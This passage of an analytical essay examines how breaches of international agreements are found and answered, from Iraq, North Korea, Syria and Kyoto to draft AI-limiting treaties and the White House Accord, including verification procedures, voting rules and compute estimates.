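### Acting before the verdict

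An interim measure protects the other states while the case is open, without assuming that F is guilty. For example, F could pay the money from its disputed catch into an account, and the panel could release it to whoever wins. This, like a needless inspection, would do little harm to F if F is innocent, so it should require much less suspicion than a finding of breach. Measures that preserve evidence often burden F even less.

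The International Court of Justice can order interim measures if it appears to have jurisdiction, the rights claimed are plausible and there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm. In March 2022, less than three weeks after Ukraine had sued, the court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, but Russia continued them.

An interim order works better if someone already holds something the accused wants. In October 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for ignoring an interim order about a disciplinary chamber for judges. The European Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funding. Poland abolished the chamber the following July, though the dispute over its replacement continued.

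Interim measures can also become a punishment without a verdict, especially if the accuser benefits from them and has no reason to hurry. They should therefore expire on a fixed date unless the panel renews them, and the accuser should compensate F if the case fails.

### Resolution 1441

The most serious modern dispute over a finding of breach concerned Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq obstructed the inspectors and stopped cooperating with them in 1998. By autumn 2002 the United States was threatening to invade.

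On 8 November 2002 all fifteen members of the Council voted for the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441* (2002). It dealt separately with past and future breaches:

- Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations.
- Iraq would have a "final opportunity to comply". It had seven days to confirm that it would cooperate and 30 days to declare all its weapons programmes. The inspectors were to resume work within 45 days.
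- False statements or omissions in the declaration, and failure to cooperate fully, would be "a further material breach", which would go to the Council "for assessment".
- The Council would then meet at once "to consider the situation". It recalled that it had warned Iraq of "serious consequences".

The inspectors also gained the power to freeze a site by stopping all movement in and around it.

Resolution 1441 itself found that Iraq had breached its obligations, but it did not specify who would decide whether a further breach had occurred. Its term "assessment" could mean a decision or only a discussion. It was also unclear who could report a further breach. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), Russia and China stressed that only the inspectors had this authority. But the Arms Control Association's *UN Security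 Council Resolution 1441* describes a duty to refer reports from both inspectors and member states.

Governments explained their votes with incompatible readings of the resolution. The American ambassador said it contained no "hidden triggers" for war, but did not stop any state from acting if the Council failed to. The British ambassador said a further breach would return to the Council "for discussion". Mexico said force would need the Council's prior, explicit authorisation. Syria said it had received assurances that nobody would use the resolution as a pretext to attack Iraq. The vague wording made a unanimous vote possible, but postponed the argument until American and British troops were at Iraq's border.

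### What the inspectors reported

Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages on 7 December and said it had no banned weapons. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, found that the declaration left many old questions unanswered. In January he told the Council that Iraq was generally giving access to sites but had not genuinely accepted disarmament.

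He also warned against treating missing records as proof of hidden weapons. Iraqi documents left about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for, but in February he said that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist".

By 7 March cooperation had improved. Iraq had begun destroying its Al Samoud 2 missiles, which exceeded the permitted range, and Blix estimated that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He added that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic.

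The United States and Britain had reached a different conclusion. On 5 February the American Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the Council that Iraq had chemical weapons stocks and mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim about the laboratories came largely from an informant in Germany, known as Curveball, whom American intelligence officers had not been able to question properly. He later admitted lying. As with E's informant, inspectors should have checked his story before anyone relied on it.

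On 7 March the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution. Under their draft, Iraq would have missed its final opportunity unless the Council concluded by 17 March that Iraq was cooperating fully. This rule was reversed, like snapback, because any of the three Western permanent members could have vetoed a conclusion in Iraq's favour. But the Council first had to adopt the rule by an ordinary vote. France said it would vote against, and the sponsors were also struggling to find nine supporters. They abandoned the draft on 17 March, and the invasion began three days later.

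### Whether the Council had to decide again

Britain's legal argument began with Resolution 678 of 1990, which authorised states to use force to free Kuwait and restore peace in the region. On this view, the 1991 ceasefire had only suspended that authority, so a material breach of the ceasefire could revive it. Resolution 1441 found a breach, gave Iraq one last chance and described what would count as failure. It required the Council only to "consider" a further breach, and the Council had held several meetings about Iraq since.

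The United States went further and argued that each state could judge for itself whether Iraq was in breach. Lord Goldsmith, the British government's chief legal adviser, wrote on 7 March that he knew of no other state that shared this view. He thought there was a reasonable case for relying on the existing resolutions but considered a second resolution the safest legal course.

Goldsmith then had to settle whether a further breach had occurred. On 15 March the prime minister's office confirmed Tony Blair's "unequivocal view" that one had. Two days later Goldsmith advised Parliament that the war would be lawful. A British inquiry led by John Chilcot reported in 2016 that it was unclear what grounds Blair had relied on. Britain's legal case therefore depended on a finding made by the head of a government that wanted to act on it.

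Opponents replied that Resolution 678 had authorised a war over Kuwait, which had ended twelve years earlier. They argued that because the Council had set the terms of the ceasefire, only the Council could decide that those terms no longer protected Iraq. They also said that an "assessment" would serve little purpose if any member could ignore it.

The opponents had the better argument, though the text gave some support to Britain's position. The UN Charter generally bans the use of force, so a state should need clearer permission to use force than a duty on others to "consider" the matter. A Dutch commission of inquiry reached a similar conclusion in 2010. No international court has ruled on the question.

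### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the United States, with British and Australian help, sent the Iraq Survey Group to look for the weapons. Its main report, in 2004, concluded that in 1991 Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks and ended its nuclear weapons programme. It found only a small number of chemical munitions, which predated 1991. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, had wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, and had left their status unclear partly to deter Iran.

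Iraq had still broken some of its obligations. It had developed missiles beyond the permitted range, and David Kay, the group's first leader, told the US Senate that Iraq had clearly violated Resolution 1441. Britain and the United States could therefore defend a narrow finding that Iraq had not cooperated fully, but they had justified the invasion mainly with the false claim that Iraq possessed dangerous weapons. A refusal to cooperate can justify more inspections or continued sanctions, but it cannot replace the missing evidence for a war.

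More time would probably have helped. Suppose officials began 95 percent sure that Iraq had large stocks, and that a round of inspections had an 80 percent chance of finding them if they existed. A round that found nothing should have reduced their confidence to 79 percent, and a second, equally thorough and independent round that also found nothing should have reduced it to 43 percent.

Supporters of the war answered that Iraq was cooperating only because of the troops at its border, who could not wait there indefinitely. They were probably right about why Iraq was cooperating, and waiting would have been expensive. But the inspectors were at work and Iraq was destroying missiles, so the danger was not obviously growing. The invasion and the fighting that followed killed well over 100,000 people, which could not be undone by correcting the finding later.

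### North Korea's two notices

An accused state can also try to leave before the others act. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two North Korean sites it suspected of holding nuclear waste, because its measurements did not match the amount of plutonium North Korea said it had produced. On 12 March North Korea announced it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty's exit clause is self-judging, much like the INF Treaty's, but requires three months' notice instead of six.

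The IAEA Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April. The Security Council urged North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions. On 11 June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel and the promise of two power reactors.

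That agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme and North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced again that it was leaving the treaty. It claimed to need only one more day's notice, because it had already served the rest in 1993. Many governments disputed this, but even a new three-month period would have ended in April. The IAEA Board referred the case to the Security Council in February. The Council's members met on 9 April, expressed concern and took no action. The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

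The notice period was useful in 1993 because the United States was willing to negotiate and had something to offer. In 2003 it achieved little because the Council could not agree on a response. A longer period might only have given North Korea more time to prepare.

Drafters could still improve the withdrawal clause. If a state suspends its notice of withdrawal, the notice should lapse, so that the state has to give a new one and start again. A notice should also trigger an immediate inspection. The treaty could keep inspections in force until any open case has ended, and require the departing state to return equipment it obtained as a member. Under the law of treaties, a state that leaves remains responsible for its earlier breaches. But a government that has expelled the inspectors will probably ignore these duties too, unless the other parties have agreed beforehand how they will respond.

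### Syria's suspended vote

The members of the OPCW responded to Syria's chemical attacks in steps, which the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) sets out. After investigators blamed Syria for three attacks, the Executive Council gave it 90 days from 9 July 2020 to do three things:

- declare the facilities where it had made and stored the weapons used in those attacks;
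- declare all the chemical weapons and production facilities it still had;
- resolve the outstanding questions about its original declaration.

On 14 October the Director-General reported that Syria had taken none of the required steps. On 21 April 2021 the conference of all the members suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Executive Council and to hold office in the organisation. Asharq Al-Awsat reported the result as 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. Syria was allowed to vote, and opposed its own suspension.

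Syria was the first member to lose its voting rights, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The penalty suited a finding based on "reasonable grounds", because the members could restore Syria's rights if the finding proved wrong. It also left Syria's duties in force, whereas expulsion might have ended its duty to admit inspectors. But the penalty came four years after the attacks, and losing one vote among 193 was unlikely to change the behaviour of a government fighting a civil war.

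The 2021 decision suspended Syria's rights until the Director-General reported that it had completed all three measures. This was stricter than the convention, which allows a suspension to last until the state "undertakes the necessary action" to comply. The condition became awkward after Assad fell in December 2024. The new government opened sites and handed over documents, but it had to discover what its predecessor had hidden before it could complete the measures.

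In November 2025 the OPCW's members changed the test for restoring Syria's rights. *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) let the Executive Council restore them "taking into account any progress made", and stated that the decision set no precedent.

Syria was still far from meeting the original condition the following spring. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), dated 24 May, records that Syria had completed none of the three measures and that 19 of 26 issues with its declaration remained open. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army was investigating. But inspectors working with the government's support had recently found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets.

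The Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. Fadel Abdulghany notes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that Syria had amended its declaration in June, and that the Council also approved arrangements on 9 July for verifying two storage sites and destroying some of the weapons. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). Syria still has to resolve the remaining issues. Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy* reports that Syria's delegation to the OPCW's next annual conference asked for a timetable for finishing the work and ending the exceptional measures that still apply to Syria.

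Restoring the rights was reasonable, because the new government was helping to uncover the weapons. But the all-or-nothing condition forced the members to choose between punishing a cooperative government and waiving their own rule. They could have planned to return the rights in stages, for example by restoring the vote when Syria opened its sites and the right to hold office when it completed its declaration. The next suspended government will probably cite Syria's case, whatever the decision said about precedent.

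### Kyoto's deadlines and appeal

The enforcement branch of the Kyoto Protocol had a deadline for almost every step. In an ordinary case, it had three weeks to decide whether to proceed. The accused country then had ten weeks to answer in writing and could ask for a hearing. After a preliminary finding, the country had another ten weeks to respond, and the branch then had four weeks to reach a final decision. The whole process took up to about eight months. If the country did not respond to the preliminary finding, the branch confirmed it, so a country could not delay the case by staying silent.

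Cases about a country's right to trade emissions followed a faster track of about four months, and Greece's case in 2008 took roughly that long. Speed mattered more in these cases because a country with unreliable accounts could otherwise keep selling emission allowances that other countries would rely on.

A country had 45 days to appeal a decision about its emissions target to the meeting of all the parties, and could do so only on the ground that it had been denied a fair procedure. The parties needed a three-quarters majority to override the decision, and they then had to send the case back to the branch. The decision stood during the appeal, so a country could not block it by appealing, unlike in the WTO. Croatia filed an appeal in 2010 but withdrew it the next year, so nobody knows how well the procedure would have worked.

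A country that exceeded its target lost 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every excess tonne, with the extra 0.3 tonnes acting as a kind of interest. On the assumptions used for the fishery, a five-year delay would call for a deduction of about 1.7 tonnes. The penalty also depended on the country accepting another target. Canada's withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the end of the treaty's five-year period for measuring emissions. The branch's quick deadlines did not help, because they could not start until the emissions accounts for the whole period were ready.

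### Matching the response to the finding

The fishing states could use the following checklist before responding to a finding against F:

1. What exactly has F done? Withholding port records is a different breach from landing 14,000 tonnes, and calls for a different response.
2. How sure are the inspectors, and has F had a chance to see and answer the evidence?
3. Could more evidence change the answer, and what can F gain while the others wait for it?
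4. If the finding is wrong, what can F get back, and who will pay?
5. What must F do to end the response, who will confirm that it has done so, and will partial progress earn partial relief?

The table suggests how far they should go at each stage.

| State of the case | Strongest response | Remedy if F is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Specific suspicion | Inspect F's ports, freeze its records and hold the money from the disputed catch | Release the money with interest |
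| Reasonable grounds, after F has had a chance to answer | Suspend F's vote or its right to trade quota until a fixed review date | Restore the rights |
| Finding after a full hearing | Cut F's next quota | Return the fish in later seasons |
| Finding upheld on review, with direct evidence of the breach | Expel F or end the agreement | Probably none |

If the breach involves a weapon rather than cod, waiting for the last stage could be disastrous. The other states should take the strongest measure they can reverse, such as sealing the equipment instead of destroying it.

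## Finding a breach under draft AI treaties between states

No treaty limits the size of the AI models a country may train, so nobody has had to decide whether a state broke such a limit. The evidence comes from drafts by people outside government. The United States and China, whose companies lead the field, have started to talk about the risks of AI but have not agreed on any limits.

### The US–China dialogue

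American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026 (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Later that week, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the channel will let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident, and he expects the two governments to share ways of testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

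Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he did not say what these would be or how they would apply. Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

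If China believed that an American weapon had chosen its own target, it could use the channel to complain. But the two governments would then have to agree on what they had promised, without a text to consult or anyone to decide between them.

### The limits in MIRI's draft

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers think that a superhuman AI built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty that would stop progress towards such a system, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues say governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

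The main limits apply to the number of operations (individual additions and multiplications) that chips perform while training a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is banned.
- Above 10²³, further training of a model that already exists is banned.
- Above 10²², training needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Up to 10²², anyone may train without permission.

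The drafters would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training. They therefore set a low limit on the computation used in training, about 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about three times as many.

Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over wording, and they cite the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests as a precedent. That limit did prevent these disputes, but the United States and the Soviet Union spent most of the 1980s arguing over measurements instead. The AI draft leaves room for the same kind of argument because it allows no margin for error above its 10²⁴ cap.

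A fixed limit on computing also weakens as training methods improve. The paper cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, two years from now 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. To slow this down, the draft restricts research. It also lets the head of its technical body lower the limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approves it.

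The Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto. The draft handles emergencies well for a month, but after that either country could restore the old limit by withholding its approval, so the decision rests with whichever one benefits more from that limit.

### How an accusation would proceed

Any country that joins the agreement can accuse another. The procedure has four steps:

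1. The accuser notifies the accused, the Council and the head of the technical body.
2. The accused acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation.
3. If the accuser isn't satisfied, it can ask the Council for help, including a challenge inspection. The Council must approve the inspection by consensus, and the accused then has 24 hours to open the site.
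4. If the Council determines that there was a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the accused give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

The draft sets deadlines of hours and days to encourage countries to wait for a ruling before they act alone. But the Council's own decision has no deadline, so the accuser may get a quick answer from the accused and then wait indefinitely for a ruling.

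The procedure could work well if the accused is a small country that neither founder wants to protect. The accused has no vote, and the two countries with the best intelligence on AI would decide its case together. But a single ally on the Council can block a finding. If China accused Britain, for example, the United States could shield Britain as Poland and Hungary shielded each other in the EU.

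### When one founder accuses the other

Suppose China accuses the United States of a breach. The draft does not bar an accused member from voting, and it expressly requires consensus for inspections, so the United States could block one.

The rule for findings is less clear. The draft requires consensus for all "proactive" Council decisions but doesn't define the word, and a lawyer could argue that judging a complaint is reactive and so doesn't need consensus. MIRI's *Summary* supports requiring consensus for findings too, since it describes the Council as performing its functions "by unanimous consensus". If so, the United States could also block a finding against itself. The same summary suggests that the Council could serve as a "neutral arbitrator", but it's hard to see how it could be neutral when its only members are the accuser and the accused.

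Changing the voting rule wouldn't solve the problem while the Council has only two members. A majority of two is both of them, so the accused would keep its veto. If the treaty excluded the accused from the vote, the accuser would decide alone. The founders can avoid both outcomes only by giving a third party a say in the decision, which could be another country or the technical body.

The technical body, in its present form, is too weak to decide whether a breach has occurred. Each Council member can veto its decisions. The Council also appoints the body's head and adopts its budget, so either founder could leave the post empty, as the United States has done with the seats on the WTO's Appellate Body.

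Scher and colleagues base their design on the view that no AI agreement would work without the United States and China, and that neither is likely to join unless the terms suit its security interests. They chose a small Council because it can change the rules quickly. They also expect both governments to insist on checking each other with their own intelligence services, so the draft leaves those services free to operate and requires the technical body to give both governments everything it learns.

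This is a reasonable guess about what the two governments would accept, since the United States and the Soviet Union never let anyone else rule on their nuclear treaties. But such an arrangement can end as the INF Treaty did, with each side accusing the other of a breach and nobody able to settle the dispute.

Sharing everything with both founding governments also endangers informants. The technical body must protect whistleblowers' names, but it may not withhold their information from either government. If an engineer reports a secret American project, the American government will receive the report and could work out who wrote it, because perhaps only a dozen people knew enough to do so.

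### Protective Actions

A country that can't get a finding can still act under Article XII, which lets any party take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and should be a last resort. Except in emergencies, the party should first try sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must publicly state what it is targeting and what would make it stop.

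The draft doesn't specify who decides whether the evidence is credible, so the attacker presumably decides. Article II also makes the case easier to prove, because training that breaks the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". China would need evidence only of an illegal training run, and wouldn't have to show that anyone intended to build a superintelligence or was close to doing so.

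The Council reviews each Protective Action afterwards. If these reviews also require consensus, an attacker on the Council can block a finding that it acted wrongly, and a victim on the Council can block a finding that the attack was justified. The other parties promise not to retaliate against "measured" Protective Actions, but without a ruling, the victim will probably decide that the action against it wasn't measured.

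The UN Charter also poses a legal problem. It prevails over other treaties, and it allows force without the Security Council's approval only in self-defence against an armed attack. The paper argues that countries may need to act before an attack because of the speed of the threat. Governments have long disagreed about how far self-defence allows this, and training a model is very different from the usual examples.

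The authors reply that a country facing what it sees as extinction will act whatever a treaty's terms are. They want the conditions for acting written down to deter cheating and limit abuse. This is a serious argument, and the conditions would be useful if an independent judge could apply them. Without one, Article XII may make attacks more likely by giving them a legal justification that the other side can't effectively challenge.

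### A cluster of 1,000 chips

Suppose the agreement is in force, and China notices that a warehouse in Texas has been drawing about 1.5 megawatts for 30 days, roughly what 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips and their cooling would need. China suspects that an American company has been secretly training a model there, but the company says it is mining cryptocurrency. Satellites may not settle the question, because Scher and colleagues expect the distinctive signs of an AI data centre mainly at sites with more than 10,000 such chips.

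An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and there are about 2.6 million seconds in 30 days. At full speed, the cluster would perform

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 million = 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations

However, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so training usually achieves only part of this speed. The total is about 5 × 10²³ at 20 percent of this speed and about 1.6 × 10²⁴ at 60 percent. It passes the limit of 10²⁴ at about 39 percent. If every figure between 20 and 60 percent is equally likely, there is a 54 percent chance that a training run of this kind exceeded the limit.

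Fortunately, China could prove a breach without knowing the exact total. It has three possible charges:

- **The chips were undeclared.** Any cluster with the power of more than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility. If the warehouse holds 1,000 of them, it breaks this rule even if nobody has switched them on.
- **The training was unapproved.** Training above 10²² operations needs approval. The cluster would pass that level in 5 to 14 hours, so a month of secret training is a breach at any plausible speed.
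- **The training exceeded 10²⁴.** This depends on the speed, and could remain in dispute even after inspectors have seen the chips.

The first charge is the easiest to prove, because inspectors only have to look inside the building. A breach of Iran's duty to cooperate with inspectors was similarly easy to prove. Drafters of AI treaties should probably include more rules that inspectors can check by counting chips rather than estimating their past use.

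To settle the third charge, inspectors could examine the trained model. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. If the company trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, the total would be

6 × (30 billion) × (5 trillion) = 9 × 10²³

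This is just under the limit. But companies often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, which can raise the factor from six to about eight and the total to 1.2 × 10²⁴, just over the limit. The draft counts the mathematical operations "done", so it probably includes the repeated ones, but the company's lawyers would argue that the repeated operations added nothing to the model. The fishing states had the same problem deciding how to count gutted and whole fish.

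The size of the training run should affect the response. Even the highest estimate is about half the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, so this model would probably be weaker than some that anyone can already download. The secrecy is more worrying, because a company that hid 1,000 chips may have hidden others.

### Two procedures for the same case

Suppose China is 60 percent sure that the warehouse holds a secret training cluster. Inspectors would find a cluster 80 percent of the time if it were there, and would wrongly report one 10 percent of the time if it were not. If they reported a cluster, China should become 92 percent sure. If they found nothing, its confidence should fall to 25 percent. China would learn a lot from the inspection, but the United States could refuse it under the draft.

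A different procedure could prevent this. Suppose five more countries join the Council, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. An inspection goes ahead unless all five others reject it within 12 hours. This is a stronger version of the rule for challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The inspectors' report then stands unless all five reject it within a week. The inspectors come from a list that both founders approved before any dispute began, and the founders can't veto the report.

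| Day | MIRI's draft | Exclusion and reverse consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | China complains | China complains |
| 5 | The United States replies that the site is a cryptocurrency mine | The United States gives the same reply |
| 6 | China requests an inspection, and the United States blocks it | China requests an inspection, and it goes ahead |
| 8 | China is still 60 percent sure | Inspectors enter and seal any AI chips |
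| 14 | China can ask for a finding, which the United States can block | The inspectors report |
| 21 | China gives up or acts alone | The report stands unless all five other members have rejected it |

If each of the five is as accurate as the inspectors and judges independently, this procedure would detect a real cluster 80 percent of the time and make a false finding about 4 percent of the time. The five would unanimously reject 59 percent of the inspectors' false reports. If one of them always sided with China, they would never reject a report unanimously, and false findings would rise to 10 percent. Allowing four of the five to reject a report would protect the United States better.

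Reverse consensus would be cruder in a treaty with only two members. An inspectors' report would stand unless both governments rejected it, so China alone could uphold any report against the United States. The inspectors would in effect be the judges, and both governments would fight over who appointed them.

Nobody could force the United States to open the warehouse under either procedure. But under the draft, it can lawfully refuse by voting against the inspection. Under the alternative, refusing would itself be a breach that everyone could see, so China would have a stronger case for sanctions without having to reveal its intelligence.

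The United States would have good reasons not to use its veto. It would want to inspect Chinese sites in future, and China would be unlikely to agree if the United States had just refused an inspection. Refusing might also provoke an attack. Reciprocity could sustain inspections in ordinary times, but it would be least reliable when a government was hiding something important, since that government would gain the most from refusing.

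The draft already allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. It would help to make a modest change and let the founders order five of these on each other without the Council's approval, much like the quotas in the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Neither founder would then have to submit to a foreign judge.

### A Council of fifteen

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an earlier draft from the institute. It appears on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work at MIRI. Its Council is much larger, with fifteen members made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. No member has a veto, and a majority can order an inspection or find a violation. The procedure is otherwise similar, with the same deadlines of 36 hours and five days and the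 same provision for Protective Actions.

The accused may vote under this draft too, but it has only one vote in fifteen. In the warehouse case, the United States would vote against an inspection and China would vote for it, so China would need seven of the other thirteen votes. If each of those thirteen states recognises a real breach 80 percent of the time, China would win the vote in more than 99 percent of real cases. If five of them were allies that always voted with the United States, its chance would fall to 50 percent.

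These figures overstate the other members' independence. Most of them have no way to monitor a warehouse in Texas, so they would rely on Chinese intelligence and American denials. Many might abstain, which would help the United States, because an inspection needs a majority of the whole Council. If the fifteen split evenly among supporters, opponents and abstainers, an inspection would get five of the eight votes it needs.

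The two drafts also differ on training runs that need approval. In the earlier one, a run may go ahead if the treaty's agency hasn't responded within 30 days, though the agency can extend that time. In the later one, no run may start until inspectors from both founders have approved it in writing. The later draft therefore gives each founder a veto over the other's medium-sized training runs, as well as over findings against itself. A dispute over whether an inspector should have approved a run could be as bitter as one over a secret cluster.

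The fifteen-member Council would be a fairer judge, but the United States and China would be less likely to accept it. The later draft lets the Council add members, so the founders could start alone and bring in others as they came to trust the system. They should agree on the first additions before signing, because once a dispute begins, each would veto any country that seemed likely to vote against it.

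### Conditional treaties

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, has proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would take effect in stages. Countries would promise to halt unsafe training if AI came too close to escaping human control. The AI safety institutes that several governments have set up would decide when that had happened.

This divides the decision in two. The institutes must first determine that the danger is real, and only then can anyone ask whether a country has failed to stop. Governments may find it easier to answer the first question honestly because doing so doesn't require accusing anyone. But that question is much vaguer than whether a training run exceeded 10²⁴ operations, and the institutes belong to governments that may not want to stop.

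The voting rule also affects how often real dangers are missed and false alarms are raised. Suppose an American and a Chinese institute each independently have an 80 percent chance of recognising a real danger and a 10 percent chance of raising a false alarm. If both must agree, they recognise 64 percent of real dangers and raise a false alarm 1 percent of the time. If either can stop training for everyone, those figures rise to 96 and 19 percent. A country that thinks a missed danger could end civilisation should prefer the second rule, but its rival may suspect that each alarm is an attempt to slow it down.

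*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) develops the proposal to set a computing threshold above which developers must submit to audits, and to let an international network of safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This makes a breach easier to define, because a country that ignores an order to pause has broken the rule, whatever anyone thinks of the danger. The difficult judgement comes earlier, when the institutes decide whether to give the order.

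### A company's violation and a state's responsibility

If the warehouse in Texas does hold a secret cluster, a company put it there, so China would still have to show that the United States itself had broken its promise.

Under the general law of state responsibility, a private company's conduct does not normally count as the state's unless the government directed or controlled it, or later adopted it as its own. But a state can still break a duty to prevent private harm. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the International Court of Justice held that the original attack was not Iran's act, but that Iran had broken its duty to protect the embassy. The court also held that the occupation became Iran's act once Iran's leaders endorsed it and refused to end it.

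MIRI's draft relies mainly on the duty to prevent, but it describes this duty in two ways that could lead to different findings. Article IV forbids a country to "permit" illegal training in its territory. If the company hid the warehouse from its own government, the United States could say it had not permitted the training. Under Article I, however, a country "prohibits and prevents" dangerous AI development, and the United States did not prevent this. Article I's wording would put a government in breach whenever a company evaded it, while Article IV's could let a government avoid responsibility by not looking very hard.

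Article IV allows a middle position between these readings. A country that discovers an illegal training run must stop it and report it to the technical body. Drafters could make this duty the main test of a breach and attach a deadline. If China told the United States about the warehouse, the United States would have, say, ten days to enter it, switch off the chips and let inspectors in. The finding would be against the company alone if the United States did so, but the United States would itself be in breach if it refused. A government that hadn't known about the run would also have a reason to cooperate, because cooperation would clear it.

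The test would be too lenient if companies in the same country kept getting caught. A government that had found five secret clusters in a year might be meeting every deadline while doing little to prevent more. The treaty could therefore also require specific precautions, such as a register of chip sales, so that others could check whether the government had made a serious effort.

Companies can also operate across borders. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers on 16 November 2026. Before then, Chinese organisations could rent computing power in overseas data centres without buying the restricted chips, according to TechRadar.

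Suppose a Chinese company rents 1,000 chips in Malaysia and uses them for illegal training. Under MIRI's draft, both governments would have a duty to stop the training, Malaysia because the chips are in its territory and China because it has authority over the company. Malaysia could inspect the building within hours, while China might know more about what the company was trying to build. A finding should therefore state separately what each government knew, what it could have done and when it acted. Otherwise each could blame the other, and the company could move its work to a third country while they argued.

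## Finding a breach of agreements among AI developers

Without waiting for a treaty, the companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, have promised to test their models, guard them and sometimes slow their work. In most cases, each company judges whether it has kept its own promises. The main exception is the European Union, where a public authority judges whether companies have met their legal duties.

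### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor that assesses them, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes any problems.

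The Accord therefore has a separate judge for each company. If an auditor finds that Google's controls don't work, the report goes to Google's directors, and Meta may never hear of it. The National Law Review points out that the Accord sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise it, sets no standards for auditors and doesn't require anyone to publish an audit. The fishing states would have a similar system if each hired its own inspector and didn't share the results with the others.

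The accord's wording makes a breach hard to establish. The signatories "believe each company should implement" the four layers. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator of national security agreements with companies says that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should", because nobody could prove such a statement false. According to the article, the accord makes a firm commitment, using "will", only when it promises regular meetings and standards. This is slightly too harsh, since the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) also says that the companies "are committed to doing this", which an accuser would have to rely on.

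Officials and the companies added some dates on 3 December 2026, according to CNA (2026):

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place.
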